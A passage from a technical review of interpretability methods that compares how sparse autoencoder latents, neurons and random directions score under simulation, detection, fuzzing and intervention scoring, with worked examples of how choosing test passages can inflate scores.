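The procedure started from random directions but may have moved them a long way, so the result does not show that random directions are easy to explain. The relevant baseline is the score before the first adjustment. The comparison with neurons is also uneven, because the procedure adjusted the directions but not the neurons. Finally, a high score does not show that the network uses the fitted direction, since a probe can recover information that the rest of the network does not use.

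### Random directions next to latents

Cunningham and colleagues compared the scores of autoencoder latents with those of random directions, individual coordinates, and the directions found by PCA and ICA. They scored 150 units from each set in each layer of Pythia-70M's residual stream. Each autoencoder had 1,024 latents, twice the number of dimensions in the residual stream. The forum post that preceded the paper, *Autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives*, used between 40 and 150 units per method.

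In the early layers, latents scored far higher than every alternative, but their advantage shrank with depth. In layer 4 they scored about the same as ICA, the best of the alternatives, so they may still have been well ahead of random directions. In layer 5, the last layer, they scored only slightly higher than the alternatives.

Cunningham and colleagues show the averages only in bar charts, with 95% confidence intervals. Readers can see which set scored higher in each layer, but they have to estimate the margin over random directions by eye.

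They also found that individual coordinates of the residual stream in Pythia-70M were no more interpretable than random directions. Researchers had some reason to expect otherwise, because transformers tend to store some information along individual coordinates, possibly as a side effect of the way the Adam optimiser rounds numbers during training. The result doesn't apply to MLP neurons, which pass through a nonlinear function one at a time, so there is more reason to treat them as natural units.

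The comparison was uneven in two ways. Cunningham and colleagues trained ICA on only about 4 million activation vectors because it converged slowly, while the autoencoders were trained on between 5 and 50 million. With more data, ICA might have matched the autoencoders in an earlier layer. They also skipped any unit whose activation varied in fewer than 20 of the 50,000 fragments. A rectified random direction is active on so much text that it would almost never fail this test, but a latent that rarely activates could. The latents' average therefore leaves out the rarest ones, which might have scored better or worse than the rest.

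The advantage may have disappeared in later layers because the autoencoders worked less well there, or because the features are more complex, since later layers build on earlier ones. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that late features are often best explained by their effect on the output, which is not part of the explainer's input.

In one of their case studies, a latent in layer 5 is active on text inside parentheses, and the tokens it promotes most strongly are all versions of a closing parenthesis. Knowing this effect makes the latent easy to understand. But the explainer receives only a varied collection of dates, acronyms and phrases, and may not detect that they all come before a closing parenthesis. Bills and colleagues had already found that GPT-4 sometimes does poorly on patterns that depend on the previous or next token. A small margin in the last layer could therefore reflect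 a limitation of the explainer more than a lack of meaning in the latents.

Some of the large margin in the early layers may not depend on what the network has learned. Heap and colleagues later found that autoencoders trained on transformers with random weights can produce latents that score surprisingly close to those from trained transformers.

### How much single latents vary

An average over 150 latents hides large differences between them. Cunningham and colleagues list the first five latents from layer 1, in the arbitrary order in which the autoencoder stores them:

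| Latent | GPT-4's explanation, in brief | Top-and-random score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Parts of names, mainly surnames | 0.33 |
| 1 | Actions by a subject or object | −0.11 |
| 2 | The letter W and words that start with it | 0.55 |
| 3 | The number 5, and more weakly names and some nouns | 0.57 |
| 4 | Legal terms and court cases | 0.19 |

The five scores average 0.31, but one is negative, meaning the predicted activations tended to be high where the real ones were low. The explanation for that latent is broad enough to apply to almost any sentence with a verb. The explanation for the highest-scoring latent combines a number with names and nouns, which seems like the kind of mixture autoencoders are supposed to separate. A latent can score high and still respond to several unrelated things, because the simulation score measures only how well the explanation predicts its activations.

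These five scores have a standard deviation of about 0.28. If the other latents vary about as much, the 95% confidence interval would be roughly ±0.05 for an average of 150 scores and about ±0.06 for the difference between two such averages. That is precise enough to confirm the large margins in the early layers, but a real difference of 0.03 in the last layer would be hard to tell from zero. These intervals are only a rough guide, because five latents are too few to estimate the standard deviation reliably and random directions may vary less.

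### Random passages, dictionary size and MLP layers

Half of the text in the main comparison came from the passages that activated each unit most, which might make any unit look easy to predict. Cunningham and colleagues therefore repeated the scoring using only random passages. Every method scored much lower, as Bills and colleagues had found for neurons. The latents still consistently beat the alternatives, especially in the early layers.

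Cunningham and colleagues think this version probably understates the latents' advantage. Ten random fragments will often contain few or no strong activations of a rarely active latent, so a correct explanation can get little credit. Rectified random directions are active far more often, so this affects their scores less.

Cunningham and colleagues found similar scores for autoencoders with between half and eight times as many latents as dimensions, although the smaller ones reconstructed the activations less accurately. Only latents are scored, so whatever an autoencoder fails to reconstruct doesn't lower the average. The average explanation score is therefore a poor measure of how much of the network's activity the latents cover. Even one of the larger autoencoders missed a lot. Replacing the layer 2 activations with its reconstruction raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly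 it predicts text, from 25 to 40.

In the MLP layers, the autoencoders found many latents that were more interpretable than neurons, but many other latents were dead, meaning that they were never active on any of the text. In an autoencoder with twice as many latents as neurons, fewer than half might be active often enough to score, which leaves fewer usable latents than neurons. In the early layers, however, a large share of latents were active.

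Cunningham and colleagues attribute the dead latents to the nonlinear function in the MLP, which leaves much of the space of possible activation vectors empty. A latent that comes to point into an empty region during training can get stuck there. Using separate encoder and decoder directions kept more latents alive but did not solve the problem. Dead latents also complicate the comparison with random directions, because the average score covers only the latents that survived. An autoencoder could therefore score well above random directions even if most of its latents were dead.

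### Other comparisons between neurons and directions

Researchers have also compared neurons with other directions without using explanation scores. In an MIT master's thesis, *Understanding Concept Representations and their Transformations in Transformer Models*, Kearney (2023) tested how accurately different sets of directions in GPT-2 Medium identified each concept in a list of linguistic concepts, such as plural nouns, past-tense verbs and repeated tokens. The neurons in the first layer of the MLP did best overall.

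This result doesn't necessarily conflict with the low scores that Bills and colleagues found for neurons, because the two methods measure different things. Kearney's test gives a set of directions a high score if it contains a good detector for each concept on the list. Explanation scoring starts from a neuron and tests whether a short description fits it. A layer could contain both an excellent detector for plural nouns and thousands of neurons that nobody can describe. Also, Kearney's "random baseline" of 0.5 is the accuracy of guessing, not a score for random directions.

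The layer pattern appeared again in an informal test of OpenAI's autoencoder latents for GPT-2 Small. In the forum post *Exploring OpenAI's Latent Directions*, the author entered a passage about the *Odyssey* into a search tool and checked by hand whether the 25 most active latents and the 25 most active neurons matched the words that activated them. All 25 latents matched, but only four neurons did. However, 22 of the latents came from the first layer. Searching one layer at a time, the author found latents better than neurons in every layer but noticeably worse in the later ones, and "pretty bad" in the last. This is weak evidence that the decline in late layers isn't limited to Pythia-70M or to automated scoring, because one person judged all the matches and the test had no random directions for comparison.

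The scoring method can also affect whether latents score higher than neurons. *Improving Neuron-level Interpretability with White-box Language Models* (2024) compared GPT-2's neurons with autoencoder latents from the same model and with the neurons of CRATE, an architecture designed to be easier to interpret. Under OpenAI's scoring method, which uses longer passages, the latents only matched GPT-2's neurons and scored lower than CRATE's. Under a method from Anthropic that uses shorter passages, the latents scored higher than both. Training an autoencoder improved scores less for CRATE than for GPT-2, probably because CRATE's neurons left less room for improvement.

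## Can the choice of test passages make a vague explanation score well?

A vague explanation can score well if it picks out the right passages. In top-and-random scoring, half of the passages come from the text on which the unit is most active, and the other half are chosen at random. An explanation such as "text containing numbers" may let the scorer tell the two halves apart. This raises the score even if the scorer cannot predict which tokens in a passage activate the unit.

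### Variation between passages and within them

The simulation score is a single correlation over all the tokens in all ten passages. If the passages are equally long, the variance of the true activations *a* splits exactly into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(a) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(\bar a_p)}_{\text{between passages}} + \underbrace{\overline{\mathrm{Var}_p(a)}}_{\text{within passages}}$$

Here *ā*ₚ is the mean activation in passage *p*, and the second term is the variance around that mean, averaged over the passages. The covariance with the predicted activations *s* splits in the same way, so the score is

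$$r = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\bar a_p, \bar s_p) + \overline{\mathrm{Cov}_p(a, s)}}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(a)\,\mathrm{Var}(s)}}$$

The first term in the numerator is large if the scorer predicts more activation in the passages that have more of it. The second term is large if the scorer finds the right tokens inside each passage. Because the score adds the two terms, it can be high even when the scorer fails to find the right tokens.

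As an illustration, suppose a unit's activations average 6 in each of five top passages and 1 in each of five random ones, with a standard deviation of 2 within every passage. The overall mean is 3.5 and each passage mean is 2.5 away from it, so the variance is 2.5² = 6.25 between passages and 2² = 4 within them, or 10.25 in total. Now suppose the scorer predicts 8 at every token of the top passages and 0 at every token of the random ones. Then

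$$r = \frac{2.5}{\sqrt{10.25}} \approx 0.78$$

The scorer has predicted nothing about individual tokens. Its correlation within passages is undefined because its predictions there never vary. Any other pair of constants would give the same score, as long as the higher one went to the top passages.

A scorer that predicted every rise and fall within a passage perfectly, but didn't predict that the top passages were higher on average, would do worse, scoring 2/√10.25, or 0.62. Guessing at individual tokens can also lower the score. If the scorer gets both averages right but adds token-by-token guesses that vary as much as the real activations do within a passage and are unrelated to them, its score falls from 0.78 to 0.61.

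How well a vague explanation can score depends on the unit. If a latent has activation 10 on one token of each 64-token top passage and 0 everywhere else, nearly all of its variance is within passages, and predicting two constants would score only 0.09. A vague explanation can score far higher on units that stay active throughout a passage, so subtracting the score of random directions doesn't cancel the effect.

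Random directions can benefit too, because choosing the top passages exaggerates any tendency for activations to stay high throughout a passage. Suppose a direction's activations are normally distributed before rectification, and all the tokens in a passage share 20% of the variance. The top 20 of 50,000 passages would average about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean, and predicting just two constants would score about 0.66. If the tokens shared no variance, the same method would score about 0.22.

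### The July 2023 forum study

This problem arose in the forum post that preceded the paper by Cunningham and colleagues. The post used the same explainer, scorer and network (Pythia-70M) as the paper. It ranked passages by average activation, which favours directions whose activation stays high throughout a passage, and it required the random passages to contain some variation in the unit's activation. It reported separate scores for the five top passages and the five random ones, as well as the top-and-random score.

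In MLP layer 1, the latents scored higher than both the neurons and the random directions. The autoencoder had 2,048 latents, the same as the number of neurons. PCA and ICA did no better than the neurons overall, although the first 30 or so principal components were highly interpretable.

An explanation about the dollar sign scored 0.38 for one latent in this layer. In one passage, the latent's activation was 4.9 at a dollar sign, 5.5 at a pound sign and 3.7 at a euro sign. The post suggests that a broader explanation covering other currencies would have scored better. The broader explanation would also have been more accurate.

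The latents kept a clear lead when the post removed their learned offsets, but they became almost useless for predicting variation in random passages.

Adding an offset to random directions made no noticeable difference, and the post suggests this is partly because an offset has two competing effects. It removes weak, noisy activations, which makes a unit easier to predict within a passage. But it also reduces the number of passages with any activation, and those that still qualify as "random" passages are more similar to the top ones. This makes the two kinds harder for the scorer to tell apart, which lowers the top-and-random score.

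In the residual stream at layer 2, the latents averaged no higher under top-and-random scoring than the basis directions, which are the stream's individual coordinates. Confusingly, the latents beat every baseline on both the top and the random passages when the post scored them separately.

This happens because some basis directions stay highly active across an entire passage. A few were active throughout text made up largely of numbers, and GPT-4 described them with phrases like "numeric values, sequences, and lists". These descriptions separated the top passages from the random ones but explained none of the variation within the top passages. The post gives examples of basis directions whose correlation was high over all the passages together but low or zero within a single passage.

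Latents can win on both halves of the text without winning on the whole, because pooling the halves adds the difference between their average activations, which neither separate score includes. The unit in the worked example scores 0.78 on the pooled passages and zero on each half. An invented latent for comparison averages 1.5 in top passages and 0.5 in random ones, again with a standard deviation of 2 within passages. If the scorer predicts both averages correctly, and its token predictions vary as much as the real activations and have a correlation of 0.5 with them, the latent scores 0.5 on each half but only 0.53 on the pooled passages.

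The basis directions also scored much higher than the random directions in this layer, but Cunningham and colleagues later found basis directions no more interpretable than random ones. Neither source explains the difference. The post covers only one layer of the residual stream, and the few very high-scoring basis directions could have pulled up its average. Cunningham and colleagues also set negative activations to zero for both kinds of direction, which seems to have been done in only some of the post's comparisons.

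### The case for keeping top passages

Cunningham and colleagues agree that random passages would be the better test if the sample were large enough. Their sample had only 640 tokens per unit, which is far too few for rare features. If a unit is strongly active on one token in 10,000, the chance of finding such a token among 640 is about 6%. Researchers would need about 1,560 passages of 64 tokens to expect ten such tokens. Requiring the unit's activation to vary within each random passage guarantees that the unit is active, but not that it is strongly active.

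OpenAI had a similar reason for reporting top-and-random scores for neurons. Atkinson and Feucht add a second reason. A polysemantic neuron may have no simple explanation that covers all its behaviour, so scoring it partly on its strongest activations gives some idea of how well the method would work if researchers had already solved polysemanticity.

The second reason is less convincing when latents are compared with random directions, because the comparison is partly meant to test whether latents have a single meaning and arbitrary directions don't. If the passages mostly show each unit's strongest activations, an explanation of a direction that mixes many features can score well even if it covers only one extreme of the mixture.

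A better argument for giving some credit for separating passages is that some units may respond to the topic or format of a whole passage. "Text containing numbers" could be the right explanation for one of them. Researchers could remove the between-passage part of the score by subtracting each passage's mean from the true and predicted activations. That would expose explanations that don't distinguish between tokens within a passage, but it would also give no credit to correct explanations of these broader units. If researchers report both the combined and separate scores, they don't have to decide in advance which kind of unit matters.

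### The case against

An explanation can also cover too many tokens, and top passages may not reveal this. EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that is active on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word 'stop'" has perfect recall because it covers every token on which the feature is active, but its precision is low because the feature is inactive on most occurrences of "stop". The top passages will contain "don't stop" and "won't stop", which fit the explanation, while five random passages may not contain "stop" at all. EleutherAI therefore describes simulation scoring as biased toward recall.

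*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* measured this bias with an "extra labels" test. The test starts with a correct list of the inputs that contain a concept and adds randomly chosen inputs until the list is twice as long. A good measure should give the longer list a lower score. In experiments on vision and language models, ordinary correlation did so for 99.9% of units when the sample included all inputs, but for only 60% with top-and-random sampling, which used 25 inputs from the top 0.2% and 25 random ones.

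The study also simulated ideal units, each active on exactly the inputs containing its concept. These simulations show how the problem depends on activation frequency. The drops below are on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Share of inputs on which the unit is active | Average drop, all inputs | Average drop, top-and-random | Trials in which the top-and-random score fell by more than 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
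| 50% | 0.478 | 0.493 | 100% |
| 10% | 0.167 | 0.029 | 92.8% |
| 1% | 0.148 | 0.003 | 22.6% |
| 0.1% | 0.147 | 0.0002 | 2.7% |

A short calculation accounts for most of this pattern. If a concept is present in 0.1% of inputs, doubling the list mislabels about another 0.1%. The chance that at least one of the 25 random inputs is mislabeled is then about 2.5%, compared with about 22% for a concept present in 1% of inputs. If none of the 25 is mislabeled, the sample contains no evidence that the explanation is too broad.

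The test probably exaggerates the problem for simulation scores. It used 50 inputs, whereas a simulation score uses 640 tokens, and even the top passages contain many tokens on which a sparse unit is inactive. The errors of real explanations also aren't random. If a unit responds to court cases, many of the wrong predictions from the explanation "legal words" will be in legal passages, which are likely to be among the unit's top passages.

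In an additional check on single-class neurons in an image classifier, *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* replaced the random extra labels with real broader categories. The top-and-random score then fell for 70% of the neurons, up from 47% with the random labels. That is still far below the 99.6% for correlation over all inputs, so the bias doesn't depend on artificial labels.

The study also tested whether each measure scores correct explanations higher than incorrect ones, using units with known functions, such as the output neurons of classifiers. On a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing is close to 0, correlation computed over all inputs averaged 0.88, the best result of any measure. With top-and-random sampling, it averaged 0.66. The drop is large, though units inside a network may behave differently from output neurons. The study also gives this sampling as the reason OpenAI's highest-scoring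 neuron explanations later did poorly in an audit that counted both missed activations and false alarms.

### Reweighting and redrawing the passages

A random sample may contain almost no strong activations, so researchers may want to oversample the highest ones. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* notes that this is acceptable if the score corrects for it. One way is to weight each passage by the number of passages it represents. If five of the top 20 passages represent all 20, each has a weight of 4. If five random passages represent the other 49,980 in a collection of 50,000, each has a weight of 9,996. In the worked example, these weights reduce the vague explanation's score from 0.78 to about 0.05.

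With such extreme weights, the five random passages account for 99.96% of the total, so the corrected score is about as noisy as one based on those five alone. A better design would also include passages with intermediate activations. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) uses importance sampling, which draws the most informative inputs more often and gives them less weight to compensate. In experiments with human raters and vision models, this cost about one-thirtieth as much as uniform sampling. The saving could differ when a language model does the scoring.

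Scores can also be noisy without any reweighting. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, 2026) scored about 250 latents from each of two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, then rescored them on new random draws of activating examples. They measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between latents. For simulation scoring, it was −0.02 on Pythia-160M and −0.05 on Apertus-8B, so a latent's score on one draw gave practically no information about its score on another.

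On Pythia-160M, the draw of test passages accounted for 59% of the variance in simulation scores, while the type of autoencoder accounted for less than 7%. The ten highest-scoring latents from two draws overlapped about as much as chance would predict, or less. Rewording the explanations but keeping the same passages left the scores fairly stable, with intraclass correlations of 0.86 and 0.93 for the two models. The scorer therefore responded consistently to an explanation's meaning, and most of the instability came from the passages.

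Averaging over many latents cancels much of the noise in individual scores, but the average still depends on the source of the text. Van der Ben and colleagues found average simulation scores between 0.57 and 0.71 for Pythia-160M across four collections, which included web text, Wikipedia and code. Using different text could therefore distort a margin even more than using different prompts.

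## How do random directions, neurons and latents fare under detection and fuzzing?

Detection and fuzzing need only yes-or-no answers, so they use less compute per passage than simulation and let researchers test an explanation on far more text. Under both methods, trained latents score well above neurons, and neurons score at most slightly above random directions. Some partly random autoencoders nearly match trained ones, but this depends heavily on which part is random.

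### Detection in *SAEBench*

*SAEBench* includes a version of detection with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, as both explainer and scorer. It covers 1,000 latents per autoencoder, leaving out dead ones, and takes its text from 2 million tokens of the Pile, a large public collection, in passages of 128 tokens. The procedure for each latent has five steps:

1. Collect the passages with the latent's highest activations, and draw some others with probability proportional to their activation.
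2. Highlight the active tokens in these passages and have the explainer write a short description.
3. Put together 14 test passages: two with the highest activations, two importance-weighted ones (which favour strong activations but include weaker ones), and ten drawn at random from the remaining text.
4. Shuffle the 14 passages, remove the highlighting, and have the scorer predict from the description which of them activate the latent.
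5. Record the accuracy, which is the share of the 14 passages that the scorer classifies correctly.

Accuracy is easy to misread here because the scorer sees ten random passages but only four chosen because they activate the latent. Suppose none of the random passages activates it, which is likely if the latent is rarely active. A scorer that ignores the explanation and always answers "none" will then be right about ten passages and wrong about four. Its accuracy will be 10/14, or 0.71, so an explanation that scores 0.71 could be useless.

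The score of a useless explanation also depends on how the scorer guesses. A scorer that picks four passages at random would average 0.59, and one that tosses a coin for each passage would average 0.50. The shuffled-explanation control would show how a particular scorer guesses.

Balanced accuracy avoids the problem by averaging the scorer's success on active and inactive passages:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{active passages identified}}{\text{all active passages}} + \frac{\text{inactive passages identified}}{\text{all inactive passages}}\right)$$

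Any constant answer now earns 0.50, because it is right about every passage of one kind and wrong about every passage of the other.

Another option is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The scorer must assign each passage a confidence score for being active. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen active passage gets a higher score than a randomly chosen inactive one, counting ties as half. If every passage gets the same score, the AUROC is 0.50. If the scorer answers only yes or no, the AUROC equals balanced accuracy.

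These invented cases, with four active and ten inactive passages, show how far the measures can disagree:

| Scorer's answers | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| "None" every time | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| "All" every time | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| Finds two active passages, no false alarms | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Finds all four active passages, four false alarms | 0.71 | 0.80 |

The last explanation in the table is informative but somewhat too broad, and its accuracy is no better than that of a scorer that always outputs "none".

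Subtracting the score of random directions removes a floor that both sets of units share, but the differences between scores are still compressed. Suppose the scorer raises no false alarms and finds three of the four active passages for latents but only one for random directions. The margin is 0.14 in accuracy and 0.25 in balanced accuracy. A margin from *SAEBench* is therefore not directly comparable with one from a test with equal numbers of active and inactive passages.

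*SAEBench* compares latents from Gemma Scope, a set of autoencoders that Google released for its Gemma 2 models, with MLP neurons, PCA components and individual coordinates of the residual stream. The latents scored significantly higher than all three, though the scores appear only in a chart. The comparison is uneven because PCA components and residual-stream coordinates are not sparse.

The benchmark has no separate random-direction baseline, but its training-progress experiment includes something close to one. It scores TopK and ReLU autoencoders at several checkpoints, starting before training, when every latent still has its random initial direction. These scores, too, appear only in charts.

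### Balanced detection and fuzzing

Paulo and colleagues avoided the 0.71 floor by testing each explanation on 100 active and 100 inactive passages. With equal numbers, ordinary accuracy equals balanced accuracy, and a constant answer scores 0.50. They also took ten active passages from each tenth of the latent's activation range, so the strongest activations are only a small part of the test.

The explainer was Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta. It received 40 passages of 32 tokens, with the active tokens marked and their activations listed. For detection, the same model then received the explanation and five unmarked passages at a time, and labelled each passage 1 if it predicted that the latent was active and 0 if not.

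Fuzzing also shows the scorer five passages at a time, but with tokens marked, correctly in some passages and wrongly in others. The scorer should accept a passage only if every marked token fits the explanation. In one of the prompt's worked examples, the explanation is "words related to American football positions". A passage with "tight end" marked is correct, while a passage about line coaches is incorrect because the marked tokens are "about" and "men".

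An explanation can do well on one test and badly on the other. Paulo and colleagues report that one latent's explanation, "verbs that link a subject to additional information", scored 0.90 in fuzzing but 0.43 in detection. In fuzzing, the scorer could match the marked word "is" to the explanation. Detection has no marks, and almost any passage contains a verb of that kind, so the explanation did little to help the scorer predict which passages would activate the latent.

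Fuzzing is also easier than simulation in one respect, because the marks show the scorer where to look. Another latent, active on web addresses with query parameters, scored 0.97 in fuzzing but only 0.19 in simulation. The scorer could easily tell a marked address from other marked text, but it couldn't predict which parts of the address would activate the latent.

Across 800 explanations, fuzzing scores had a rank correlation of 0.75 with simulation scores, compared with 0.44 for detection scores. Paulo and colleagues attribute this to the sparsity of latents. When a latent is zero on nearly every token, predicting its activations mostly means finding the few tokens where it is active, which is close to what fuzzing tests. Fuzzing scores also correlated best with human ratings of 81 explanations, at 0.69, compared with 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

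### Latents, sparsified neurons and a random autoencoder

Paulo and colleagues scored neurons from Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and latents from autoencoders for both models. They made the neurons sparse by counting only the 32 or 256 most active ones at each token. The table shows the median score for each set, including their random TopK autoencoder and the shuffled-explanation control, with the interquartile range in brackets.

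| Units | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 131,000 latents | 0.76 (0.67–0.86) | 0.74 (0.63–0.85) |
| Gemma, 16,000 latents | 0.73 (0.63–0.83) | 0.70 (0.59–0.79) |
| Gemma, top 32 neurons | 0.62 (0.54–0.70) | 0.59 (0.53–0.64) |
| Gemma, top 256 neurons | 0.59 (0.53–0.65) | 0.57 (0.52–0.62) |
| Llama, 262,000 latents | 0.81 (0.71–0.86) | 0.83 (0.68–0.85) |
| Llama, top 32 neurons | 0.55 (0.51–0.62) | 0.53 (0.50–0.59) |
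| Llama, top 256 neurons | 0.54 (0.49–0.60) | 0.53 (0.50–0.57) |
| TopK autoencoder with random weights | 0.55 (0.50–0.60) | 0.54 (0.50–0.59) |
| Randomly assigned explanations | 0.51 (0.45–0.57) | 0.51 (0.45–0.58) |

The larger Gemma autoencoder scored 0.21 higher than the random one in fuzzing and 0.20 higher in detection. In fuzzing, three quarters of the trained latents scored at least 0.67, while three quarters of the random ones scored 0.60 or less, so the difference doesn't come from a few exceptional latents.

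Explanations of the random latents scored only 0.03 or 0.04 higher than randomly assigned explanations, so they carried a little information, as we would expect if arbitrary directions reflect some of the content of the text.

This is quite different from the result for BERT, where annotators found patterns in the top sentences for random directions as often as for neurons. The choice of passages probably explains much of the difference. Bolukbasi and colleagues looked only at the ten highest activations, whereas Paulo and colleagues gave equal weight to every tenth of the range. A random direction's top passages may come from one cluster of similar text, while different combinations of features activate it on other passages. An explanation of the cluster would then fail on most of the test.

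Trained latents show a milder version of the same effect. When Paulo and colleagues wrote explanations from the top passages alone, the explanations were more specific and better at ruling out inactive passages, but they missed more of the weakly active ones. The median fuzzing score was 0.73, compared with 0.77 when the explainer saw passages from across the activation range. One latent responds to "buffer" in many senses and to the television character Buffy. The explanation written from its top passages covered only buffers and scored 0.74 in detection, while the one written from passages across the range covered both and scored 0.93.

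Making neurons sparser raised their scores slightly. Reducing the number of active neurons from 256 to 32 added 0.03 in fuzzing and 0.02 in detection on Gemma, and 0.01 or less on Llama. Sparsity alone therefore seems unlikely to close the gap of about 0.15 between Gemma's neurons and its latents. The table has no scores for neurons without top-*k* selection, so the full effect of sparsity is unknown.

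Llama's neurons scored about the same as the random autoencoder. That autoencoder is not a proper baseline for Llama, because its number of active latents roughly matches that of the trained Gemma autoencoders. But the neurons' median scores are at most 0.04 above those for randomly assigned explanations, so the neurons are probably not much better than random directions.

A weakness of all these tests is that a broad explanation is often enough to separate active passages from inactive ones. Most latents are active on less than 0.1% of the text, so randomly chosen inactive passages have little in common with the active ones. Paulo and colleagues suggest drawing inactive passages from text that activates similar latents. They cite other work in which many explanations failed to distinguish a latent from its close neighbours. Harder passages would probably lower the scores of trained latents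 more than those of random ones, which are already lower.

### Scoring an explanation by its effect on the output

Paulo and colleagues also proposed intervention scoring, which tests whether an explanation describes how a unit affects the model's output. Their motivating example is a latent in layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words about reputation. The text that activates it has no simple description, and its detection score was only 0.6.

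They took prompts that end at the first token on which the latent is active, increased the latent's activation, and recorded which next tokens became more likely. They gave these tokens for ten prompts to the explainer, the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, which summarised what the latent promotes, for example "numbers".

To score the summary, they had Gemma continue 30 other prompts by up to eight tokens, both with and without the intervention. A scorer then estimated how probable the explanation was as a description of each continuation. The score is the average increase in log probability:

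$$S = \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(z \mid \text{text with intervention}) - \log p(z \mid \text{text without})\big]$$

Here *z* is the explanation. Suppose the scorer assigns "numbers" a probability of 0.02 given the altered text and 0.005 given the normal text. The score for that prompt is ln(0.02/0.005), or about 1.4. If the intervention doesn't have the effect the explanation describes, the score will be near zero.

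A strong enough intervention could make the model repeat a single word, which would be trivial to explain. Paulo and colleagues therefore compared only interventions of equal strength, measured by how much they shift the model's next-token probabilities (the Kullback–Leibler divergence). They adjusted each latent's intervention until it was within about 10% of the target divergence.

One control used explanations shuffled among latents in the same layer. The other was a random TopK autoencoder with 131,072 unit-length directions drawn uniformly, keeping only the 50 most active at each token. Its encoder and decoder used the same directions. It had to be sparse because the procedure selects prompts by where a latent first becomes active.

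Trained latents scored higher than both controls, especially under stronger interventions. Their scores also rose in later layers, probably because those layers are closer to the output. But the effects of random latents remained uninterpretable even in later layers, so being close to the output isn't enough to make a direction's effect easy to describe. This supports the view that trained latents capture something that arbitrary directions don't.

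However, the random directions may have been at a disadvantage. In GPT-2, uniformly drawn directions changed the output less than directions drawn from the activation covariance. If Gemma behaves similarly, a uniform direction needs a larger push to have the same effect on the output, which could move the activation vector far from anything the model normally produces. The output might then change in ways that no short phrase describes. Testing directions drawn from the covariance would show how much of the gap this explains.

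Intervention scores had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores. So some latents that look hard to explain from the text that activates them are easy to explain from their effects. Cunningham and colleagues had suspected this of late-layer latents in Pythia-70M.

### Partly random autoencoders

The most direct challenge to explanation scores comes from Korznikov and colleagues, whose paper appeared in February 2026 and has since been revised. They report in the abstract that random baselines match trained autoencoders in interpretability (0.87 versus 0.90). Their comparison involves a different kind of randomness from the one in which Paulo and colleagues found large margins, so the two results may not conflict.

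Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders with 73,728 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with about 160 latents active at each token. For each version they drew 200 latents at random, excluding those active on fewer than one token in a million. GPT-4o-mini wrote an explanation of each latent from up to 15 of the passages that activated it most strongly. A separate copy of GPT-4o-mini then classified 100 passages, 50 that activated the latent at various strengths and 50 that didn't.

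This detection test uses equal numbers of active and inactive passages, so a constant answer scores 0.50 rather than 0.71. A majority of inactive passages therefore does not explain the baselines' high scores.

The abstract does not specify which baseline scored 0.87. The closest figure in the body of the paper is 0.88, for a BatchTopK autoencoder with a soft-frozen decoder (the milder version, with the cosine limit of 0.8), compared with 0.90 for the fully trained version. The 0.87 may come from the same baseline in another type of autoencoder, or from an average. BatchTopK is a variant of TopK that keeps the largest activations across a batch of tokens, so some tokens can have more active latents than others.

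The abstract gives two other pairs of figures, which can be traced in the appendix. In sparse probing, a classifier tries to recognise a labelled concept, such as a profession, from the single most relevant latent. The abstract's baseline score of 0.69, against 0.72 for trained autoencoders, matches the frozen decoder. In causal editing, researchers swap latent values so that the model, for example, places Paris in Japan but still associates it with the French language. The baseline score of 0.73, against 0.72 for trained autoencoders, matches the soft-frozen decoder. The abstract therefore compares trained autoencoders with whichever baseline did best on each measure, and no single baseline matched them on every measure.

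| BatchTopK version | Variance reconstructed | Sparse probing | Causal editing | Explanation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 | Mean 0.90 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 | Mean 0.88 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 | Shown only in a chart |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 | About 30% of latents above 0.7 |

The appendix tables cover another layer of Gemma and a layer of Llama-3-8B, but they contain no explanation scores. The explanation results also come from a single training run of each version.

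### Why the frozen part matters

An explanation score depends only on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines. Neither the explainer nor the scorer is given the decoder direction. If an encoder has learned to detect court cases but the decoder direction is random, the latent will reconstruct the activation vector badly and still have an excellent explanation.

When the decoder is frozen at random directions, those directions influence which text the encoder learns to respond to, because training pushes the encoder to activate a latent where adding its decoder direction reduces the error. But the encoder can still adapt to the network's activations, so each latent's activation pattern is learned. A high explanation score with a frozen decoder therefore doesn't show that random directions are easy to explain.

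A soft-frozen decoder is less random still. A cosine similarity of 0.8 corresponds to an angle of about 37 degrees. If **r** is the starting direction, the decoder direction **d** can move as far as

$$\mathbf{d} = 0.8\,\mathbf{r} + 0.6\,\mathbf{u}$$

where **u** is any direction of length 1 perpendicular to **r**. If **u** is a real feature, **d** has an overlap of 0.6 with that feature. That is roughly thirty times the typical overlap of a random direction in this layer.

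Korznikov and colleagues interpret this baseline differently. They argue that a decoder direction is extremely unlikely to start close enough to a given feature to reach it exactly, so the strong results must come from small adjustments to nearly random directions. They call this lazy training and suspect that ordinary autoencoders work the same way. After 10% of its training steps, one ordinary autoencoder already reconstructed 82% of the variance, while the cosine similarities between its decoder directions and their starting values were still concentrated near 0.8.

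Their calculation rules out an exact match with an arbitrary feature, but a latent with an overlap of 0.6 is hardly random. If an ordinary autoencoder moves its decoder about that far in the first tenth of training, the soft-frozen version resembles an ordinary one stopped early. *SAEBench* found that many of its measures had reached most of their final value by 50 million tokens, also a tenth of the full training run. The soft-frozen decoder may therefore score 0.88 more because autoencoders learn quickly than because they need to learn little.

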